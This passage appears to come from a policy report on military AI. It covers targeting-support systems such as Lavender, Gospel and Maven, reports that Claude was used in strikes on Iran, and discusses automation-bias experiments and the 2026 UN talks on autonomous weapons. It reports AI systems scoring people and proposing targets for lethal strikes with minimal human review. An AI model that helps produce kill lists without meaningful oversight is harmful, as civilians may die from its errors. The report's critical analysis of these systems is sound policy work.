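The IDF, Israel's military, denies most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that no AI system identifies militants or predicts who is one, and that analysts must examine every target independently. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender's use in collecting and analysing information, so the dispute is about what Lavender does.

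The evidence on the scoring is against the IDF. The officers who spoke to +972 are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account, but three anonymous people familiar with the systems also described the scores to the Post. The two groups may overlap. Both sides could be right about the quality of review, because the IDF describes what its orders require and the officers describe what they did.

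The Post's findings suggest that practice varied widely. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support each of Lavender's predictions fell from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post to conclude that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. Their conclusion goes further than the Post's evidence, which includes a source who said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

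The facts about Gospel, which marks buildings, tunnels and other structures, are less disputed because the IDF publicized it. The IDF announced in a press release on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The IDF says that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that its tools have reduced harm to civilians, a claim that outsiders have no good way to check.

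Neither program is an autonomous weapon. In a later article, +972 Magazine itself wrote that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. Even if the GGE's rules had been binding in 2023, they would not have applied to any strike that began with a name from Lavender and an officer's approval.

### The American strikes on Iran

The United States has confirmed less about its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", which he did not name, to sift data. He said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

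Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that Pentagon data show a surge in use of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, during the campaign. The data do not establish what Maven did in particular strikes, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) had called its exact use unclear in March.

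Accounts of Claude's role in the bombing of Iran come from journalists. Claude's maker was in dispute with the Pentagon at the time. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the military used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. "Identify targets" could mean anything from summarising reports about a known missile base to proposing a building nobody had looked at before.

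Critics have focused on the speed of the campaign. A coalition of civil society groups said in June that AI had enabled strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). We can't infer from this rate how long each review took, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets before the war. Working around the clock, five teams would have had about seven minutes for each target, and a hundred teams more than two hours.

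The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the number of strikes, and part of Maven's appeal is that it needs few people. Kahn and colleagues recount that, before 2026, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000.

In the worst incident, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed around 175 people. Asia Times reported in March that it was not publicly known whether the attackers had used AI. Without that information, the strike is not evidence for or against decision-support systems.

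### Do people catch the machine's errors?

The best-known military cases of automation bias, or trusting a computer too much, are the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 that Sharkey cites. The software mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated tracking and identification went wrong and units were used to leaving the system on its automated settings. The crews' trust in the system therefore came partly from their units' usual practice.

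People can also die when operators trust a system too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A few disasters aren't enough to establish how often people make either mistake, so researchers have turned to experiments.

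Horowitz (the official who presented the Pentagon's revised directive in 2023) and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the image hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

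People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that further knowledge corrects this. People also switched more often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively.

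The experiment has serious limits as evidence about war. Switching isn't an error in itself, since the advice was often right. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. They were also members of the public, whose mistakes in the experiment would not kill anyone.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time the researchers counted only mistakes in which someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and used only the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice and civilians in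 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging for people who believe in training, though the study can't separate the effect of West Point's courses from differences in who chooses to go there. The cadets were already much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice answers right against the civilians' 52%. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. The civilians also took the test earlier, in 2022, when AI was less familiar.

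The set-up is the bigger problem in applying the study to how soldiers review targets. The subjects were future officers who had only seconds to look at each aircraft, so the study comes closer to soldiers under time pressure than its predecessor. But they faced no danger, exhaustion or commander demanding more targets. They also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer with Lavender's list began with a name that the software had already marked. The measure counts only people who changed their answers, so it misses anyone who independently made the same mistake as the AI.

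Research on automation bias outside the military is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who tend to rush through as many tasks as they can. Experts doing something close to their real jobs showed much weaker bias or none. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but its users might catch a smaller share of them.

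The experiments suggest that skilled people who have time and care about the result can catch many of a machine's errors. The officers in +972's report described nearly the opposite conditions, and their main problem may have been their orders rather than their psychology. If superiors tell an officer to treat a list as an order, he will approve the names on it whether or not he trusts the software. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish psychological causes from orders, and training can achieve less when orders are the cause.

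### Counting wrong approvals

In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers approve all 900 correct ones and catch some of the errors.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong recommendations approved | All recommendations approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A fifth | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| Four fifths | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

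The better reviewers prevent 60 wrong attacks that the worse reviewers would have approved, but more recommendations can easily cancel that gain. If the software makes 10,000 recommendations with the same error rate, reviewers who catch four fifths of the errors still approve 200 wrong ones, more than the worse reviewers approved out of 1,000.

Careful review also takes much more staff time. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours. At half an hour each, the same work takes 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. An army could hire more reviewers, but it would then lose much of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

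Real reviewers would also reject some correct recommendations, and the fighters they spared might go on to kill people. The table also counts attacks rather than deaths, although a single wrong approval may kill one man on a road or a whole family at home.

### Should new rules cover these systems?

Campaigners want rules for decision-support systems, but mostly outside the treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had guaranteed, among other things, that the speed and scale of operations stay within users' "cognitive capacities" and that somebody makes a deliberate, informed decision about each use of force. The Human Rights Watch briefing leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty. Stop Killer Robots, where the moratorium call originated, asked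 governments in August for a treaty on autonomous weapons only, although it mentioned reports of harm from other military AI in Gaza and Iran.

The moratorium would cover "any AI system," so it would treat software that finds tanks in aerial photographs the same as software that scores civilians by their phone records. The case for stopping the scoring software is much stronger, because a wrong score is harder for a reviewer to spot than a tractor mistaken for a tank.

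In Geneva, Australia said that the GGE's text was not meant to capture decision-support systems, and Israel resisted wording that might cover external sources of information. There is a good tactical argument for leaving these systems out. Many armed forces already use or are testing them. According to Human Rights Watch, for example, Britain tried out a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and said it cut work that had taken hours or days to minutes. Governments that might accept limits on a drone like the V2U are unlikely to give up tools that their headquarters depend on, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block the whole instrument. But an army could then escape the rules by adding a nominal human approval to an otherwise autonomous weapon.

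Others think existing law and good training are enough. The duty to verify targets applies whatever tools an army uses. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a Political Declaration on military AI. It says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that a May 2025 GGE draft also called for measures against automation bias, but only for LAWS. The West Point results give this position some support.

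Its weak point is the word "feasible". An officer with 400 names to review by morning can say that 20 seconds each was all he could manage. Human Rights Watch replies that an army can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This is persuasive when the army chooses the pace of a bombing campaign, but much less so when an enemy rocket launcher is about to fire. The law doesn't clearly separate the two situations, so more precise rules would be useful even if they added no new principle.

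At the GGE's session in March 2026, the United States refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The phrase was meant for LAWS, but it would be a poor standard for decision support too. An officer who sincerely believes that the software is nearly always right acts in good faith when he approves its list of targets without reading it. Whether he met the standard would then depend on how much "care" requires.

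### What rules on human review would add

Human Rights Watch's conditions are general, but more specific rules could set how long a person has to review a recommendation, what information they get and whether they can refuse it. None of these rules would require banning the software.

A rule on time could set a minimum length for each review or limit how many targets one person may approve in a shift. IHL does neither. A minimum is easy to check in a computer log, but no single figure suits both a tank in a field and a man in a block of flats, and an officer can let the time pass without examining the target. A limit on approvals seems better because it removes the incentive to hurry. Either rule would need an exception for attacks already under way.

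**Information** may matter more than time, because an extra hour doesn't help a reviewer who sees only a name and a score. A rule could entitle reviewers to see the evidence behind a recommendation, to know that software produced it, and to have at least one source that the software did not use. The Post found that senior Israeli commanders often did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human intelligence. The IDF used to require two human sources, which shows that an army can work with a rule of this kind. But it relaxed the requirement in 2023, which shows how quickly an army can loosen an internal rule in wartime. A treaty rule would be harder to relax. Armies could also make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, as in the aircraft experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best remedies for automation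 bias make people verify the advice independently.

Pressure from superiors can weaken an approving officer's **power to refuse** a recommendation. One of +972's sources remembered superiors shouting for more targets, and each refusal counts against an officer in that position. Rules could forbid quotas, let a reviewer send a recommendation back for more evidence, and require a named person to record the reasons for each approval. The record would also show what the officer knew and how long he looked, which would help a court decide whether a mistaken strike was reckless.

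An army could test whether its reviews work by planting known errors among the recommendations in exercises and counting how many its officers catch. It would then know whether they catch closer to a fifth of the errors or four fifths. Outsiders would probably never see the results, and rules on review would be at least as hard to verify as rules on autonomous drones.

Rules on review would do little about decisions that people make before the software runs. Two of +972's sources said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive. If the sources are right, a reviewer could have caught all of Lavender's errors and still approved attacks that killed whole families, because commanders set the limit on civilian deaths.

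## What have states agreed to do next?

The text that governments adopted in September 2026 is not a treaty. On 21 November the parties to the CCW gave a group of governmental experts two years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be binding. Most governments had asked for more than this, but "most" can refer to any of several counts that measure different things.

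### What the numbers measure

The largest count of states supporting a treaty is 130, from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The project, which works closely with Stop Killer Robots, counts states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since its monitoring began. A state can be counted without backing any particular rule. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower figure halfway through the November conference, but that doesn't necessarily mean support had fallen, because the 130 is a running total from years of statements.

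Fewer states have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Brazil read out a statement for 42 of them in September 2025. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists these states, including three that only observe the CCW. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria then joined a working paper that the United Nations (2025) published for the November meeting, bringing the total to 46. Another 26 states followed in March 2026, partly through a statement by the African Group, and four more in the GGE's final week. That makes 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

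The 76 states backed drafts from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, so their support doesn't automatically extend to the weaker text of 4 September. They also agreed only to negotiate "an instrument", which might be voluntary. France and Germany joined the statement of 42 states. Yet in November 2026 both argued for a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a summary of Guardian reporting.

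Support for a treaty is weaker among the governments that speak most in the GGE. Automated Decision Research found that 13 of the 26 most active states at the March session supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. The 13 supporters are half of that group, while 130 states would be about two thirds of the UN's membership.

Even more states have voted in favor of General Assembly resolutions, but these make milder requests. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later.

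| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Votes for in the full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 | That CCW parties complete the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | – | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

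Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise between the two votes of 2024 to five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, recording a yes in the full Assembly. Small changes in the totals may therefore reflect attendance more than opinion. The requests changed more than the totals, from a report in 2023 to negotiations in 2026, which almost as many states supported. However, a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could still vote yes.

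The opponents changed too. In 2023 they were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to the United Nations record. In October 2026 they were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China abstained both times.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, first jointly called for a treaty in October 2023 and asked states to conclude it by 2026. They repeated the call on 25 August 2026 and said the GGE's work "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations. By then states had almost no chance of meeting the deadline, since even the fastest plan put forward that autumn would not have produced a draft until 2027.

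### The Review Conference of November 2026

That plan came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reported that they wanted a new CCW protocol, but their proposal listed no prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the conference's committee on new weapons, suggested a slower timetable. The United States offered five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

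| | Seven countries | Schialer's draft | United States | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Negotiate | Discuss | "Elaborate, by consensus" |
| Outcome | Draft protocol | Draft protocol | Non-binding guidelines | An instrument, with its legal nature undecided |
| Time allowed | 2027 | Until 2028 | Five years | Two years |
| Meeting days | 25 | 15 in each year | – | – |

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. The parties could not adopt an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, campaigners suspected Russia of trying to avoid criticism of its drones in Ukraine. That may be part of the reason, but Russia had used the same objection to disrupt the CCW's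 meeting in 2024.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold (2026) blames both countries in his title, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had dragged out the talks in bad faith, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because the United States could oppose a treaty without trying to wreck the meeting. The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Britain also preferred a non-binding agreement, while Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one.

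China's openness commits it to little if it keeps to its own definition, which covers hardly any weapon an army would want. The United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but still declined to accept a binding treaty.

Løvold reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

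The lack of a commitment to a binding protocol matters more than the choice of verb, since people elaborating an instrument argue over draft paragraphs much as they would in a negotiation. The seven countries and Schialer had both specified a protocol, which is a treaty, but under the adopted mandate any one party can block the finished text from becoming one. Deferring that decision could have one advantage for supporters of strict rules, because a government may accept stronger wording while it still expects the result to be voluntary.

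The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one. It requires the GGE to produce an instrument, whereas from 2024 to 2026 the group could only formulate "elements of an instrument".

### Achievement or delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that people could find the outcome encouraging or disappointing, and urged governments to start work the following Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and asked states to act on the 163 votes in the First Committee.

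Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Before the conference, the coalition had told states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

If states had followed that advice, the CCW would probably have had no group working on autonomous weapons after 2026, because the GGE's mandate was about to run out. That might have pushed governments to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as earlier failures did with mines and cluster munitions, or it might have left them with no talks at all. The compromise keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but it gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

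### The case against a treaty

Russia set out the opponents' case at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions. This is a reasonable starting point, since a new treaty would not make an already illegal attack more illegal.

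Governments disagree about what existing law requires. Israel and Norway, for instance, differ on whether a commander must be able to act on a new judgement after launch. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A treaty could settle such questions, but only if its drafters avoided the kind of ambiguity that helped them agree in September.

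Opponents also fear that a ban would deprive them of useful weapons. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and the United States had earlier pointed to benefits such as precision, according to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași*, a report on the failed talks of 2021. If a future weapon would spare civilians, banning it now could lead to more deaths. A mistaken ban would also be hard to undo in a forum that works by consensus.

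This is a good argument against prohibiting all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC and the main campaign groups don't propose that. It is weaker against limiting how long a munition may search a road. It applies to the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons, where the disagreement is about whether software will ever judge people reliably enough in war, and whether reliability would be sufficient. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that better technology could not fix the ethical problem.

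The opponents' most practical argument is that a ban would matter little if only countries that don't make the weapons accepted it. Some diplomats held this view, according to Vårt Land's *Null framgang i arbeidet for å forby drapsroboter* (2021). If all 130 supporters ratified a treaty but Russia didn't, Russia could keep using the V2U. If Ukraine ratified, it might have to give up weapons that Russia kept.

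Campaigners reply that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions changed behaviour even though the largest military powers did not join. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, so Vårt Land overstates the change when it describes them as banned in practice throughout the world. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. But the treaty led its parties to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and most countries that once made mines stopped. A treaty without the main powers can therefore reduce the number of weapons and users, but it offers little protection to a country whose enemy has not joined.

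The supply of autonomous weapons would be harder to limit than the supply of mines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or even build some of them. This is a reason for urgency, as she argued, but it also means that closing a few arms factories would achieve less than it did with mines.

### Three routes to binding rules

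**Consensus in the CCW** is the route states have chosen for now. Its great advantage is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part. But its record is poor. The parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. Consensus was originally more a habit than a strict requirement. According to an old United Nations record of a meeting on the CCW's mines protocol, the parties had at that point never decided anything by vote. The new mandate explicitly requires consensus, so the experts can't outvote an objector.

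A CCW protocol binds only states that separately consent to it, so Russia could allow one to be adopted without joining it. It still resists one, perhaps because other governments would judge its weapons by the agreed standard anyway. The most likely result by 2028 is a text close to the September 2026 version, with modest rules that the major powers could accept. Supporters might restore some safeguards from earlier drafts, but a ban on anti-personnel weapons would require Russia and the United States to change their positions substantially.

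**A conference under Article 8** would begin with a written proposal from one or more CCW parties for a new protocol. According to Stop Killer Robots, the UN Secretary-General would then ask every party for its view, and if at least 65 agreed, the UN would convene a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW. Russia could not prevent the conference from meeting.

Seventy parties have said they are ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, which is enough to pass the proposal if all of them supported it. It would fail if six of them declined and nobody replaced them. Some probably would decline, because agreeing to negotiate by consensus in Geneva is different from agreeing to bypass Russia and the United States.

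Opponents might also regain their veto when the conference comes to adopt a protocol, so this route is better for starting negotiations than for finishing them. Under Article 8, the conference adopts a protocol in the same manner as states adopted the CCW, which they did by consensus in 1980. Opponents could attend and insist on the same rule. Supporters could answer that Article 8 lets a majority call the conference so that a minority cannot stop new law, but they would have to win that argument before they could adopt anything.

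**A separate treaty** would avoid the CCW's procedures. Willing governments could set their own rules, vote when they disagreed, and include the ban on anti-personnel weapons and the duties on manufacture and transfer that the GGE dropped. They could also work quickly. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can agree treaties in 15 months. The Mine Ban Treaty took about 14, from Canada's invitation to negotiate in October 1996 to the signing in December 1997.

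Such a treaty could begin with a group of governments, as the mines treaty did, or with a vote in the General Assembly, which called the conference that produced the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. The 163 votes of October 2026 were for negotiations inside the CCW, so they don't amount to support for such a treaty. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain also wants the subject to stay in Geneva. France and Germany would be important early members, but neither seems ready to join.

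A separate treaty would probably have the strictest rules but the fewest military powers as members. The CCW is still the better option for a government that mainly wants to restrain Russian or American weapons soon, if it produces anything. A government that wants a clear standard for its own forces, suppliers and allies has less reason to wait for the CCW. States can prepare one of the other routes during the two-year mandate, and a credible plan to leave the CCW talks might make opponents in Geneva more flexible.

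### How could anyone check compliance?

The CCW has few ways to check compliance. Its parties file annual compliance reports, which depend on what governments choose to disclose. UNODA lists an analysis of these reports among the papers for the 2025 meeting. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented any review of how states carry out the convention at the November conference.

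Inspectors could count missiles or mines in a warehouse, but they would learn little from counting drones, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software. An army could also install different software after passing an inspection. Inspectors would still have doubts even if they could read the code, because software that recognises people might be used to attack them or to call off an attack when somebody walks into view.

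Physical features are easier to check. Inspectors at a demonstration could see whether an operator can deactivate a munition, whether it shuts down when its time limit expires, and whether it stays inside its set area. They could not be sure that every munition in service had the same settings, but a manufacturer would find it hard to deny selling a weapon that could not be deactivated.

Records could help investigators check an army's claim that an operator chose the target of a disputed strike. The control station could save the operator's name, the image on the screen and the time, and immediately send an outside body a hash of the file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Investigators could later ask for the file and check it against the hash. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the record since the strike, though the operator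 might still have approved the target without looking. The army could also refuse to hand over the file.

Without such cooperation, investigators would depend on wreckage for evidence. In Zaporizhzhia, they could read the drone's computer because Russia had not encrypted it. A treaty that made such evidence more damaging would give armies a stronger reason to encrypt their drones' data.

Governments would therefore do much of the day-to-day checking themselves, through the lawyers who review new weapons and the officials who buy them. That can work in a country where ministers answer to courts and a parliament, but foreign governments can't rely on it if the reviews stay secret. A treaty could require each state to publish a summary of every review, including the types of target, the limits on area and time, and how the weapon can be deactivated. Other parties could then question a state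 about a specific weapon and compare its answers with what investigators found after a strike.
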